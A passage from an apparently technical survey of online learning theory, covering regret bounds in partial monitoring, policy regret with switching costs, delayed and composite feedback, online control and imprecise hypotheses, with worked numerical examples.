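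Bartók and colleagues answered this in 2014 for games without degenerate actions. Lattimore and Szepesvári completed the classification in 2018 and corrected errors in the earlier proofs. Their algorithm, NeighborhoodWatch2, compares each action only with its neighbours and moves probability to degenerate actions as described for c = 1/2. Its regret grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors, but the bound contains a game-dependent constant that can be arbitrarily large even for fixed numbers of actions and outcomes.

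### Why paying for information leads to T^(2/3)

*On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) explains the classes by how much regret an agent must incur to gain information, which is little in easy games and much more in hard ones. The inspection game shows how this amount determines the regret rate.

Take c = 3/4. The agent inspects each item with a fixed probability γ, and otherwise uses Hedge to choose between passing and blocking. After an inspection it knows what both would have cost, and it gives Hedge these two costs divided by γ. The estimates are at most 1/γ, and the agent makes about γT inspections, so the term ηT/8 in the Hedge bound becomes ηT/(8γ). The inspections themselves add at most cγT. In total,

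regret ≤ (ln 2)/η + ηT/(8γ) + cγT.

With the best learning rate, the first two terms sum to √(T ln 2 / (2γ)). Inspecting less often saves money but makes the estimates noisier. For a million items, the best γ is about 0.54%, so the agent inspects about 5,400 items. Those inspections add at most about 4,000 to its regret, and the noise adds at most about 8,000. The total bound is about 12,100.

No algorithm can improve on this rate. Suppose each item is bad with a probability of either 49% or 51%, and the agent doesn't know which. It needs thousands of inspections to find out, and each one adds about 0.25 more loss than a guess. If it makes far fewer, it chooses the worse action about half the time and loses 0.02 each time, or about 10,000 over a million items. In general, m inspections add a loss proportional to m, and the remaining uncertainty adds about T/√m. These two losses are of the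 same order when m is about T^(2/3).

With c = 1/4, the same uncertainty does no harm. When about half the items are bad, inspecting has a lower expected cost than passing or blocking, so the agent doesn't need to know which of those two is better. Uncertainty matters only when the share of bad items is near 25% or 75%, and there the agent can get the information it needs by inspecting, which adds little to its loss. If the share is 24.9%, for example, the best action is to pass, but an agent that inspects all million items loses only 0.001 more on each than one that passes them all, or 1,000 in total.

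### Label-efficient prediction and apple tasting

The inspection game is a case of label-efficient prediction, in which an agent must incur a cost to learn whether a prediction was right. In a closely related problem, apple tasting, one of the agent's ordinary predictions also reveals the truth. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025) defines it as a game in which predicting 1 reveals the true label and predicting 0 gives no feedback. For example, an agent can taste an apple, at a cost of 1 if it is bad, or throw it away, at a cost of 1 if it is good, and only tasting reveals which it is. Tasting alone lets the agent estimate the difference between the two costs, so the game is locally observable and the rate is √T.

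*The Price of Partial Information with Switching Costs* (2026) studies a more general version in which the costs can be any numbers between 0 and 1, and one action reveals both costs while the other, the blind action, reveals nothing. If the revealing action showed only one of the two costs, the regret would be linear. The paper's algorithm, comparison probing, is simple:

1. Take the blind action by default, and in each round start a "probe" with probability κ.
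2. During a probe, take the revealing action and keep a running total of how its costs compare with those of the blind action.
3. Stop the probe as soon as the revealing action has cost more in total since the probe began.

A probe that ends costs at most 1 more than the blind action would have, and the agent starts at most about κT of them. The agent also loses at most 1 each time it fails to start a probe that would have lasted for the rest of the game, which happens about 1/κ times on average. The regret is therefore of order κT + 1/κ. Setting κ = 1/√T makes each term √T. For a million rounds, κ is then 0.001 and each term is 1,000. The rate remains √T even if every change of action adds a cost. In bandit games, such a cost raises the rate to T^(2/3), as the next section explains.

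### Exploration by optimisation

An agent can inspect at a fixed rate in any globally observable game, but in an easy game this wastes the chance to do better. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019), in *Exploration by Optimisation in Partial Monitoring*, give an algorithm that calculates how much to explore in every round:

1. Use exponential weights on the estimated costs to propose a probability q(a) for each action a that could be the only best one.
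2. Solve a convex optimisation problem to find the probabilities p to use in place of q, together with a function for estimating cost differences from signals. The solution minimises a worst case over outcomes, which combines the extra cost of playing p instead of q, any bias in the estimates, and their noise.
3. Draw an action from p, observe the signal and update the estimates.

In the inspection game with c = 1/4, suppose exponential weights assigns probability 0.5 to passing, 0.3 to blocking and 0.2 to inspecting. Randomizing between passing and blocking makes little sense, because exactly one of them is wrong for each item. The agent can move 0.3 from each to inspecting, so that it passes with probability 0.2 and inspects with probability 0.8. This lowers the expected cost by 0.15 whether the item is bad (from 0.55 to 0.40) or good (from 0.35 to 0.20), and makes the agent four times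 as likely to learn which it is.

In general, this change lowers the expected cost by min(q(pass), q(block)) × (1 − 2c). The reduction is zero at c = 1/2, where the game changes from easy to hard, and negative for larger c. With c = 3/4, the change would add 0.15 to the expected cost.

If V is the largest value that the minimum in step 2 can take, the expected regret is at most

(ln K)/η + ηTV.

For c = 1/4, V is small. Suppose passing is at least as likely as blocking under q. Relative to passing, the cost of inspecting differs by at most 3/4 and the cost of blocking by 1. After the change the agent inspects with probability q(inspect) + 2q(block), so the noise is at most

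((9/16) q(inspect) + q(block)) / (q(inspect) + 2q(block)) ≤ 9/16,

however small the probabilities are. Without the change, the denominator would be only q(inspect), and the noise could grow without limit. The proof also requires the agent to inspect with a probability of at least η, which adds at most 1/4, so V is at most 13/16. With the best learning rate, the regret over a million items is then at most about 1,890, compared with 12,100 for c = 3/4 and inspections at a fixed rate.

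Lattimore and Szepesvári also prove bounds for whole classes of games. In this table, m is the largest number of different signals any one action can produce, and c_G is a constant that depends on the game. The example has K = 3, m = 2, c_G = 3 and T = 1,000,000.

| Games without degenerate actions | Regret bound | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full information | √(2T ln K) | 1,480 |
| Bandit | √(2TK ln K) | 2,570 |
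| Locally observable | 2mK^(3/2) √(3T ln K) | 37,700 |
| Globally observable | 3(c_G T/2)^(2/3) (ln K)^(1/3) | 40,600 |

The bound for locally observable games must hold for every game with three actions and two signals per action, so it is about 20 times the bound calculated for the inspection game. At this horizon, the general bounds for easy and hard games are almost equal. An agent that knows its game should calculate V for that game.

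The 2019 paper was the first to give an efficient algorithm for easy, non-degenerate games whose regret bound contains no arbitrarily large constant. Lattimore and Szepesvári had already proved a similar bound in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (2019), but that proof didn't produce an algorithm. For hard games, c_G can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes, and they believe this growth is unavoidable. They also don't know the right dependence on K for easy games. The highest lower bounds they cite are of order √(KT) and d√T, where d is the number of outcomes, and they guess that the true order is d√(KT).

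### When the outcomes are random

If each outcome is drawn independently from one fixed distribution, regret can grow as slowly as ln T, even in hard games. In *Exploration by Optimization with Hybrid Regularizers*, Tsuchiya, Ito and Honda (2024) look for one algorithm that achieves this rate for random outcomes and nearly the best rate against an adversary. Their proof uses the self-bounding technique described earlier for delayed bandits.

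Exponential weights are a poor fit for this purpose, because no known algorithm based on them alone gets down to ln T. Tsuchiya and colleagues replace them with a two-part regulariser. One part is a "log-barrier", a penalty of −ln x on each probability x, which rises steeply as x approaches zero. The other is an entropy penalty on 1 − x. For easy games with random outcomes, the regret is of order

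K²m² ln T · Σ_a 1/Δ_a,

where Δ_a is the gap between the average cost of action a and that of the best action. If 10% of the items are bad and c = 1/4, the gaps are 0.15 for inspecting and 0.8 for blocking. For a million items this comes to about 3,900 with constants dropped, compared with about 445,000 for the best earlier bound of this combined kind. Against an adversary, the regret is of order mK^(3/2) √(T ln T).

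For hard games, the same paper gives the first combined algorithm with ln T regret when outcomes are random. All these results assume that there is a single best action and that no action is degenerate.

### Infinitely many outcomes

The classification theorem covers games with finitely many actions and outcomes. With infinitely many outcomes, there are more than four classes. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (Di Gennaro, Eldowa and Cesa-Bianchi, 2025) reports that Lattimore showed in 2022 that for every power p between 1/2 and 1, some game has minimax regret of about T^p.

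The four classes reappear in linear partial monitoring, where costs and signals are linear. In each round, the adversary chooses a vector. The cost of an action is a weighted sum of the vector's entries, and its signal is one or more other weighted sums of them. *Information Directed Sampling for Linear Partial Monitoring* (2020) proved the classification for random noise around a fixed vector, and Di Gennaro and colleagues proved the matching rates for adversarial costs. Their algorithm is a version of exploration by optimisation that fixes the form of the estimates in advance, so the agent optimises only the action probabilities.

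Within a class, regret also depends on the quality of the signals. Suppose an agent with K actions sees ε times the cost of its own action plus (1 − ε) times the average cost of all the actions. The average cancels when the agent compares two actions, so the game is easy for any ε above 0. But the agent has to divide the remaining difference by ε, which amplifies the noise. The regret is of order (1/ε)√(KT ln K), and Di Gennaro and colleagues prove that this is tight up to logarithmic factors. At ε = 1%, the regret is 100 times that of an ordinary bandit, although both games belong to the same class.

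An agent can have √T regret without ever observing its total cost. In a linear duelling bandit, the agent chooses a pair of options and incurs the sum of their costs, but observes only the difference between them. The agent can use these differences to find the best option, then choose it for both places in the pair.

These results apply only when the adversary can move its vector in every direction. The vectors that represent a finite game usually don't satisfy this condition, so the 2025 bounds don't replace the earlier ones for finite games.

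### Using information about each item

An inspector usually knows something about an item before deciding what to do with it. *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) adds this information, called a context, to the model. In one example, a service answers questions with a cheap language model or an expensive one. Querying the expensive model costs 1, and serving a wrong answer from the cheap model costs more than 1. The service must query the expensive model to learn whether the two agree, so this is a form of apple tasting. If a wrong answer costs 3, the query is worth making when the probability that the models disagree is above 1/3.

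The comparator is now the best action for each context. An earlier method achieves the best rates in T, but in every round it must solve an optimisation problem that has no known efficient algorithm. Balagopalan and colleagues use a prediction program to estimate how likely each outcome is, then apply one of two simple exploration rules.

For hard games, the agent usually takes the action with the lowest predicted cost and otherwise picks one of the K actions at random. For easy games, it gives every other action a probability of 1/(K + κ × gap), where gap is the difference between that action's predicted cost and the lowest, and κ is a constant. The action with the lowest predicted cost gets the remaining probability. Each action therefore adds gap/(K + κ × gap) to the predicted extra cost, which is always less than 1/κ. With N candidate models of the outcomes, the regret is of order mK√(T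 ln N) for easy games and grows as T^(2/3) (ln N)^(1/3) for hard games.

These guarantees assume that the outcomes are random given the context and that one of the N models is exactly right. They allow an adversary to choose the contexts, but such an adversary can make learning impossible if there are infinitely many possible rules. In *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025), the agent labels points between 0 and 1, and the correct label changes at an unknown boundary. The adversary always presents the midpoint of the interval that still contains the boundary, so the agent can only guess at random or pay an expert. Each answer only halves the interval, so the agent's expected cost is the same in every round and its regret is linear. With N possible boundaries, the search would end after about log₂ N answers.

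The order in which the learner judges items greatly affects how many mistakes it makes. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies a learner that sees the whole pool of items and chooses which to judge next. It calls a set of rules learnable if, when one of the rules is correct, the worst-case number of mistakes grows more slowly than the number of items. For example, if apples are good up to some unknown level of ripeness and bad beyond it, the learner can taste them from least to most ripe and throw away the rest after the first bad one, which is its only mistake.

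## What if an action changes the costs that come later?

A fishing crew decides each day whether to take a small or a large catch. A large catch is slightly better that day but leaves fewer fish for the next. The cost of each choice therefore depends on what the crew did the day before.

| | Small catch today | Large catch today |
|---|---|---|
| Small catch yesterday | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Large catch yesterday | 0.9 | 0.8 |

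Over 10,000 days, a crew that always takes a large catch has a total cost of about 8,000, while one that always takes a small catch has a total cost of 2,000. Yet the large-catch crew has zero regret as defined so far, because in ordinary regret the comparator's cost is calculated on the days the crew actually had, when the fish were already depleted. A small catch on each of those days would have cost 0.9, more than the large catch did.

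An algorithm with low ordinary regret therefore usually takes the wrong action. Each small catch costs 0.1 more than a large catch on the same day, so the crew's ordinary regret is 0.1 times the number of small catches. For two actions over 10,000 rounds, the Exp3 bound is about 167. A crew that follows Exp3 therefore takes a small catch on an expected 1,670 days or so at most, and its total cost is at least 5,000 higher than if it had always taken small catches.

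### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed a different comparison. Write c_t(a_1, …, a_t) for the cost in round t after the agent has taken the actions a_1 to a_t. Policy regret is

E[Σ_t c_t(A_1, …, A_t)] − min_a Σ_t c_t(a, …, a).

Policy regret compares the agent's total cost with the total cost it would have incurred by following the comparator from the start. For the large-catch crew, policy regret is about 6,000. Against an oblivious adversary, policy regret equals standard regret, because past actions don't affect later costs.

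Arora and colleagues point out that an algorithm can achieve low ordinary regret by raising the costs of the actions it is compared with. If taking some action always makes every action cost 1 in the next round, an agent that repeats it has almost no regret, even though its total cost is almost the highest possible.

No algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every adaptive adversary. The proof works like the earlier example of a trap that the agent may enter in its first round. The agent has K actions, so there must be at least one action, y, that it takes in round 1 with probability at least 1/K. The adversary makes every action cost 0 in round 1. If the agent took y, every action costs 1 from then on, and otherwise every action still costs 0. The agent's expected cost is therefore at least (T − 1)/K, or about 1,000 in the running example (K = 10, T = 10,000), while always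 taking some other action would cost 0. Ordinary regret is zero because all actions cost the same in every round. Full information doesn't help, because the agent has no warning before it acts.

A later section covers permanent effects like this one. The positive results here all assume some limit on an action's later effects. Arora and colleagues assume that the adversary has bounded memory, meaning that the cost in round t depends only on the current action and the previous m actions. In the fishing example m is 1, and for an oblivious adversary it is 0. They compare this assumption with a 2008 result by Ryabko and Hutter, who showed that an agent can eventually learn in environments that allow rapid recovery from mistakes.

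### Holding each action for several rounds

If costs depend on the last m actions, an agent can find out what a constant action costs by taking it for longer than m rounds. Arora and colleagues turn this idea into a wrapper for any bandit algorithm:

1. Divide the game into batches of τ rounds, with τ greater than m.
2. At the start of each batch, ask the algorithm for an action and take it in every round of the batch.
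3. At the end of the batch, give the algorithm the average cost of those rounds as if it were the cost of a single round.

The algorithm plays T/τ rounds with costs between 0 and 1, and each of its rounds stands for τ real ones. With Exp3, its regret in real terms is at most

τ · √(2(T/τ)K ln K) = √(2τKT ln K).

This is still ordinary regret, measured on costs that the previous batch may have influenced. But only the first m rounds of a batch can depend on the previous batch's action. From then on, the adversary's memory contains nothing except the action the agent is holding, so the comparator's cost is the same under both definitions. The difference is at most m per batch, which gives

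policy regret ≤ √(2τKT ln K) + mT/τ.

An incomplete batch at the end adds at most τ. Longer batches reduce the second term but leave the algorithm with fewer observations. The best τ is (2m²T/(K ln K))^(1/3), which gives a bound of order (mK ln K)^(1/3) T^(2/3).

In the running example with m = 1, the best batch length is about 10 rounds. The bound is then about 3,150, compared with 679 for Exp3 when actions have no later effects. The fishing crew has only two actions, so it does better with batches of 25 days. Exp3 then receives an average cost near 0.8 for large catches and near 0.2 for small ones, and policy regret is at most about 1,230.

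The agent can use a batch length τ of order T^(1/3) without knowing m, but the bound then grows in proportion to m + 1 and applies only if τ is greater than m. If the agent knows m, the bound grows only in proportion to m^(1/3). For m = 10, batches of 44 rounds give a bound of about 6,770.

The method turns a regret bound of order T^q into a policy regret bound of order T^(1/(2−q)), so algorithms that already learn slowly become even slower. For example, a T^(3/4) bound for choosing a point in a continuous range with bandit feedback becomes T^(4/5).

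### Switching costs and the T^(2/3) lower bound

A common special case of memory is a charge for changing actions. An investor pays a commission when moving from one stock to another, and a factory loses production while it reconfigures a line. The standard model adds 1 to the agent's cost whenever its action differs from the previous one. The comparator never switches, so it never incurs this charge. Batching limits the number of switches to T/τ, so the bound has the same form as before.

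Arora and colleagues had no lower bound and didn't know whether batching was necessary. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) gives a sequence of costs against which no algorithm can do much better than batching. One of two actions always costs slightly less than the other, by ε = T^(−1/3). Both costs rise and fall together along a random walk whose steps have a typical size of 1.

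An agent that stays with one action sees only the walk, which doesn't depend on the gap ε. When it switches, it observes a change equal to a random step plus or minus ε. One such observation is weak evidence of which action has the lower cost, so the agent needs about 1/ε² = T^(2/3) switches to tell. As with the costly inspections in the previous section, switching often enough to learn adds about T^(2/3) to the total cost, and guessing adds about as much. For T = 10,000, the gap is about 0.046 and T^(2/3) is about 464.

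The argument depends on the walk, because if the costs in different rounds were independent, the agent could take one action for a long block, switch once, and compare averages. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that when costs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, an agent can keep regret to √T, apart from a factor that grows extremely slowly, while switching on the order of ln ln T times. Their method works in stages and drops the clearly worse actions after each stage. Over 10,000 rounds with ten actions, it has five stages and makes at most 50 switches.

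The proof had one weakness. Costs are supposed to stay between 0 and 1, but a random walk of 10,000 steps typically strays about 100 from its starting point. Smaller steps would keep it in range but would no longer hide the gap. Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013) solved this in *Bandits with Switching Costs* with a multi-scale random walk. In an ordinary walk, the level in round t is the level in round t − 1 plus a random step. In theirs, the step starts from an earlier round, whose number comes from writing t in binary and changing the last 1 to 0. Round 180 is 10110100 in binary, so its level is the level of round 176 (10110000) plus a step. Round 176 builds on round 160, which builds on round 128, which builds on round 0, so round 180 is only four steps from the start. In 10,000 rounds, no level is the sum of more than 14 steps, which keeps the costs in range with high probability.

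The new walk must also prevent the agent from learning much from a few switches. The agent gains information only when it takes different actions in a round and in the earlier round which that round builds on. A switch can therefore help only with pairs of rounds that lie on either side of it, and there are at most 14 such pairs at any point in the game. Independent costs have no such limit because every round builds on the same fixed level, so one switch gives the agent a useful comparison in every later round.

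The resulting theorem says that every bandit algorithm has an expected regret of at least

K^(1/3) T^(2/3) / (100 log₂ T)

on some sequence of costs. With Arora and colleagues' upper bound, this settles the rate as K^(1/3) T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. The constant is tiny, however. In the running example the lower bound is about 0.75, and it exceeds the ordinary bandit lower bound of √(TK)/20 only after about 3 × 10^15 rounds. The theorem shows how regret must eventually grow, and says almost nothing about games of realistic length.

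If a switch costs c instead of 1, the rate is multiplied by c^(1/3), so making the switching cost eight times as high only doubles the rate. Dekel and colleagues also show that an algorithm whose regret before switching costs is of order T^α must make about T^(2(1−α)) switches on some sequence. For Exp3, with α = 1/2, an adversary can therefore force a number of switches that grows almost in proportion to T.

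### When seeing every cost helps

Under full-information feedback, an agent can learn without switching actions, and switching costs no longer change the rate. Shrinking Dartboard, an algorithm that Dekel and colleagues credit to a 2010 paper by Geulen and others, shows why. It uses the same weights as Hedge but redraws its action only occasionally. After playing action a and incurring cost c_t(a), it keeps a with probability exp(−ηc_t(a)), and otherwise draws a new action from Hedge's updated probabilities.

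This leaves the probability of each action in each round exactly as it is under Hedge, so the expected cost before switching is the same. The agent redraws with probability at most η per round, which adds at most ηT switches. The regret is therefore at most

(ln K)/η + ηT/8 + ηT,

and with the best learning rate this is √(4.5T ln K). In the running example it is about 322, compared with 107 without switching costs and about 3,150 for batched Exp3. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues and Dekel and colleagues describe this as the first evidence that bandit feedback can worsen the growth of regret in T, even with two actions. Earlier gaps between the two kinds of feedback involved the number of actions, or very large sets of them.

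Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues use a simple construction to show that an agent with full information can't handle every adversary with a short memory by switching rarely. In each round, the adversary gives every action the same cost, which is whatever the agent's previous action would have cost in the bandit game with switching costs. The agent sees the cost of every action, but because the costs are identical, it learns only what its previous action would have cost. The game is therefore as hard as the bandit game, and regret grows as T^(2/3). The adversary needs a memory of only two rounds, one to know the previous action and one to know whether that action was a switch.

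Their own proof allows costs to drift outside a fixed range. To keep them within it, one can replace the plain random walk with the multi-scale one and halve the costs to make room for the switching charge.

| What the cost depends on | Full information | Bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Current action only | √T | √T |
| Current action, plus a charge for switching | √T | T^(2/3) |
| Current and previous action, in any way | between √T and T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
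| Current action and two or more previous ones | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Whole history | T | T |

The table gives the rates known by the end of 2013, without logarithmic factors. Full information covers only the current round, so the crew learns what a large catch would cost today, but not what today would be like if they had taken small catches all month.

### Costs that arrive in pieces

The effects of an action may also add up over time. A company that advertises on radio, television and the web sees its total sales each week, but can't tell how much came from each advertisement or each week's spending. This is the harder version of delayed feedback mentioned earlier, in which costs arrive in pieces and the agent sees only their sum. Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and Mansour introduced it in 2018 as composite anonymous feedback. An oblivious adversary splits the cost of each action, which is at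 most 1, into d + 1 parts that arrive in the round of the action and the next d rounds.

This is a game with a memory of d rounds, so batching would give regret of order T^(2/3). Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues (2021), in *Nonstochastic Bandits with Composite Anonymous Feedback*, reduce this to order √((d + 1)KT). The improvement is possible because the parts only add, so apart from a few rounds at the end, the agent's total cost is the sum of the costs of its actions, and changing action adds nothing. The agent has to repeat each action long enough to measure its cost, but longer blocks don't help, so the block length can stay fixed as T grows.

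Their algorithm, CoLoWrapper, also works with any suitable bandit algorithm:

1. Draw an action and hold it for a block of at least 2d + 1 rounds.
2. Ignore the costs until the last d + 1 rounds of the block, when every part that falls due belongs to the current action.
3. Add up the costs of those d + 1 rounds, divide by 2d + 1, and give the result to the bandit algorithm as the cost of the action.

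Step 3 divides by 2d + 1 because the parts in the sum come from only 2d + 1 rounds of play, and each of those rounds contributes at most 1. A single round's cost can be as high as d + 1, so one could also bound the sum by (d + 1)², but dividing by this larger number would shrink the costs more than necessary and raise the regret bound.

If blocks had a fixed length, an adversary that knew when they began could put all the high costs at the start of each block, where the agent ignores them. CoLoWrapper therefore ends its blocks at random times. The agent tosses a biased coin in every round, and a block ends when the coin lands heads after at least 2d tails in a row. The bandit algorithm must also be stable, meaning that its probabilities change little from one update to the next, so that the random position of a block has little effect on what the agent does.

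With d = 100 in the running example, √((d + 1)KT) is about 3,180, compared with about 1,050 for costs that arrive whole and labelled after 100 rounds. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove a lower bound that matches their upper bound up to a logarithmic factor, so labels reduce regret by this much against an adversary. They help much less when costs are random. According to the same paper, Pike-Burke and colleagues showed in 2018 that in that case an agent who knows the average delay has regret of the same order with or without labels.

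The blocks can be too long for the method to be practical, which the rate does not show. Blocks are shortest on average when the coin lands heads with probability 1/(2d + 1), but even then they last about 545 rounds when d is 100. A game of 10,000 rounds contains only about 18 such blocks, hardly enough to compare ten actions. The agent must also know an upper limit on d. For unknown d, *Adversarial Bandits with Multi-User Delayed Feedback* (2023) cites a variant of Exp3 by Wang and colleagues with regret of order √(d + K ln K) · T^(2/3).

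### Controlling a system whose past fades

In a physical system, an action may have some effect forever, but the effect usually becomes smaller. Suppose x_t is the difference between a room's temperature and its target in hour t, u_t is an adjustment to the heating, and w_t is the effect of the weather. A simple model is

x_(t+1) = 0.9x_t + u_t + w_t.

Each adjustment changes all later temperatures, but less than a ten-thousandth of the change remains after 88 hours, so the memory is effectively about 88 rounds long.

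*Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances* (Agarwal, Bullins and colleagues, 2019) studies the general version, in which x, u and w are vectors and known matrices replace 0.9 and 1. For each round, an adversary chooses a bounded disturbance w_t and a convex cost function of x_t and u_t, which the agent learns after acting. The comparator is the best linear controller, a rule that sets the adjustment to a fixed multiple of the current state, such as u_t = −0.4x_t. Each controller's cost is what it would have incurred if used from the start, so this is policy regret.

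The assumption of strong stability limits how long the past matters. Roughly, a controller is strongly stable if, in suitable coordinates, it shrinks the state by at least a fixed fraction γ per round when there are no new disturbances. All the controllers in the comparison must be strongly stable, and the agent must have one of them before it starts. The agent can then ignore everything that happened more than about (ln T)/γ rounds ago, up to a constant factor that depends on the system.

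Bounded memory alone would suggest a rate of T^(2/3), but Agarwal and colleagues achieve √T, apart from a factor of ln T. The agent has an advantage that the fishing crew lacks. It knows the matrices and sees the state, so after each round it can calculate the disturbance exactly:

w_(t−1) = x_t − 0.9x_(t−1) − u_(t−1).

The weather doesn't depend on the heating, so once the agent knows the past disturbances, it can calculate what the temperature would have been under any other rule and what that rule would have cost. It has full information about alternative histories as well as alternative actions.

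The agent still needs an efficient way to search for a good rule. Adjusting k in u_t = −kx_t directly is awkward because the state contains powers such as (0.9 − k)^10, so the cost is not convex in k. Agarwal and colleagues instead keep one stable controller fixed and add to its output a weighted sum of recent disturbances, with weights that the agent learns. The state is linear in these weights, so the cost is convex in them, and rules of this form can approximate every controller in the comparison closely enough.

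The agent updates the weights by gradient descent with a step size η. If it changed them abruptly, the current state would reflect old weights and the agent's real cost could be far from the calculated one. But if G is the steepest slope of the costs, the weights from h rounds ago differ from the current ones by at most hηG. Adding this up over a memory of H rounds gives a difference of order H²ηG. If L limits how strongly any one past choice affects the cost, and diam is the greatest distance between two possible sets of weights, then

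policy regret ≤ diam²/η + ηG²T + ηLGH²T.

With the best step size, this is of order √((1 + H²)T) when the other quantities are constants. The last term comes from the agent's movement, and it resembles the term that Ryabchenko and colleagues obtained in 2026 when they converted delayed feedback into immediate feedback. In both cases the term grows with the distance the agent has moved since an earlier point, either because the feedback is about that point or because the system still reflects it. With a fixed delay d as well as a memory of H rounds, the two terms add, and gradient descent has regret of order √((1 + H² + d)T). A memory of 10 rounds then adds about as much as a delay of 100 rounds.

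If the agent doesn't know the matrices, it can't reconstruct the disturbances exactly. *The Nonstochastic Control Problem* (Hazan, Kakade and Singh, 2019) gives the first efficient algorithm with sublinear regret for this case, of order T^(2/3). *Logarithmic Regret for Adversarial Online Control* (2020) proves that regret can grow as slowly as ln T if the agent does know the system and the costs are known quadratic functions, so that the adversary controls only the disturbances. The proof converts the problem into one with delayed feedback and avoids movement costs altogether.

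The constants in all these bounds depend on how stable the system is. In Agarwal and colleagues' theorem, they grow as a power of 1/γ, so the guarantee weakens as the effects of past actions take longer to fade, and the bound grows without limit as γ approaches zero.

### Markov decision processes that start again

Control theory deals with states that vary continuously. When the number of states is finite, the usual model is a Markov decision process, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. The fishing problem is an example with two states, "small catch yesterday" and "large catch yesterday".

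A bandit problem with switching costs is also a Markov decision process, with the previous action as its state. Dekel and colleagues use this to show that regret in Markov decision processes with adversarial costs and bandit feedback must grow as T^(2/3) if the process runs without interruption. Regret can grow more slowly if the process regularly returns to the start.

*A Unified Analysis of Nonstochastic Delayed Feedback for Combinatorial Semi-Bandits, Linear Bandits, and MDPs* (Zierahn, van der Hoeven and colleagues, 2025) studies processes of this kind with delayed feedback. For example, a delivery robot might leave the same depot each morning and take H steps before returning. Each day is an episode, and T now counts episodes. An oblivious adversary sets the cost of every action in every state for each day. The agent learns only the costs along the route it took, d_t days later. The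 comparator is the best fixed policy, where a policy is a rule that chooses an action for each state and step.

Because of the reset, an action can affect costs for at most H steps. The reset also removes the cost of changing policy, because the robot is back at the depot whichever policy it used the day before. Each policy thus behaves like a single action in an ordinary bandit problem. There are far too many policies to keep a separate weight for each, but the expected cost of a day can be calculated without them. It is the sum, over all steps, states and actions, of the probability that the robot takes that action in that state at that step, multiplied by the corresponding cost. The agent can therefore work with a list of HSA probabilities, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions per state. These probabilities must be consistent with one another, since the robot can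 leave a place only as often as it arrives there.

From here the method resembles Zimmert and Seldin's algorithm for delayed bandits. The agent divides each observed cost by an upper bound on the probability of that step, and chooses its next policy with a two-part regulariser. To keep the effects of noise and delay apart, the proof uses the fact that the errors in the missing cost estimates are uncorrelated. The variance of their sum is then the sum of their variances, so the errors partly cancel and don't multiply the delay term. If the agent knows the transition probabilities, the regret is of order

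H√(SAT) + H√D,

up to logarithmic factors, and this is optimal once T is large enough.

With H = 10, S = 20, A = 5, T = 10,000 and a delay of 100 episodes, each term of the bound is about 10,000, while the highest possible cost is 100,000. In the best earlier bound, by Jin and colleagues in 2022, the delay term was larger by a factor of (HSA)^(1/4), which makes it about 56,000. If the agent must also learn the transition probabilities, the delay term stays the same but the other term becomes H²S√(AT), or about 447,000. The bound then exceeds the highest possible cost, so it guarantees nothing for this value of T.

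These figures leave out constants that matter here. The full theorem for known transitions has a further term of 1338 · d_max · H²S²A² · ln(HSAT), where d_max is the longest delay. This term grows only logarithmically with T, so it doesn't affect the rate. But with the numbers above, it keeps the bound higher than the highest possible cost until the robot has made roughly 450 billion trips.

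## What can be guaranteed when no model of the world is exactly right?

The bounds for the delivery robot let an adversary set the costs, but they assume that fixed probabilities govern where each step leads. Balagopalan and colleagues similarly assume that one of the agent's N models is exactly right. The assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses is usually called realisability. It is hard to justify when the environment is more complex than the agent. A kitchen robot may be able to describe its own arm with fixed probabilities, but no list of hypotheses that fits in its memory contains an exact description of the people around it.

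Exp3 needs no model, but it would have to treat each policy as a separate action, and the delivery robot has 5^200 policies. The agent needs hypotheses in a problem that large, even if all of them are incomplete.

### Hypotheses that leave some things open

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) uses hypotheses that only partly specify what will happen. Each hypothesis is an imprecise model, which assigns to each action a convex set of outcome distributions (one that contains every mixture of its members) instead of a single distribution. In each round, an adaptive adversary called "nature" may pick any distribution from the set for the agent's action. A hypothesis is true if nature always picks from its sets, so a vague hypothesis and a more specific one can both be true.

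*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) motivates such sets with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix. People usually pay less for a bet on the second urn, whichever colour they bet on. No single probability explains this, because the chances of red and black must add up to 1. But if someone assumes only that the chance of red is between 40% and 60%, and values each bet by its worst case, a bet that pays $100 on either colour is worth $40, compared with $50 for the first urn.

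Appel and Kosoy apply the same rule to actions. They use rewards between 0 and 1, which are 1 minus the cost. Write f_M(a) for the lowest expected reward that hypothesis M allows for action a. The maximin value of M is max_a f_M(a), the most that an agent who knew M could guarantee in each round. Regret against M is

T · max_a f_M(a) − (the agent's expected total reward),

when nature behaves in the worst way that M allows.

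Suppose action A always gives a reward of 0.6, while action B's reward can vary arbitrarily between 0.3 and 0.9. The maximin value is 0.6, so an agent with low regret is guaranteed about 0.6 per round. If B in fact always gives 0.9, and the agent's hypothesis class also contains this more precise hypothesis, the guarantee rises to 0.9, because the regret bound holds for every true hypothesis in the class. Without the more precise hypothesis, the guarantee stays at 0.6, no matter how often B gives 0.9.

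A simple test meets both guarantees. Suppose each payment is 0 or 1, so that the numbers above are averages, and T = 10,000. The agent starts with B and switches permanently to A if B's total after n rounds falls more than √(n ln T) below 0.9n. If B really averages 0.9, a mistaken switch is so unlikely that the expected regret is below 1. If nature lowers B's payments, the agent's total when it switches is at most about 8 less than 0.6 a round would have given, because whatever B paid above that rate earlier offsets some of the later shortfall.

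### What the weaker comparator gives up

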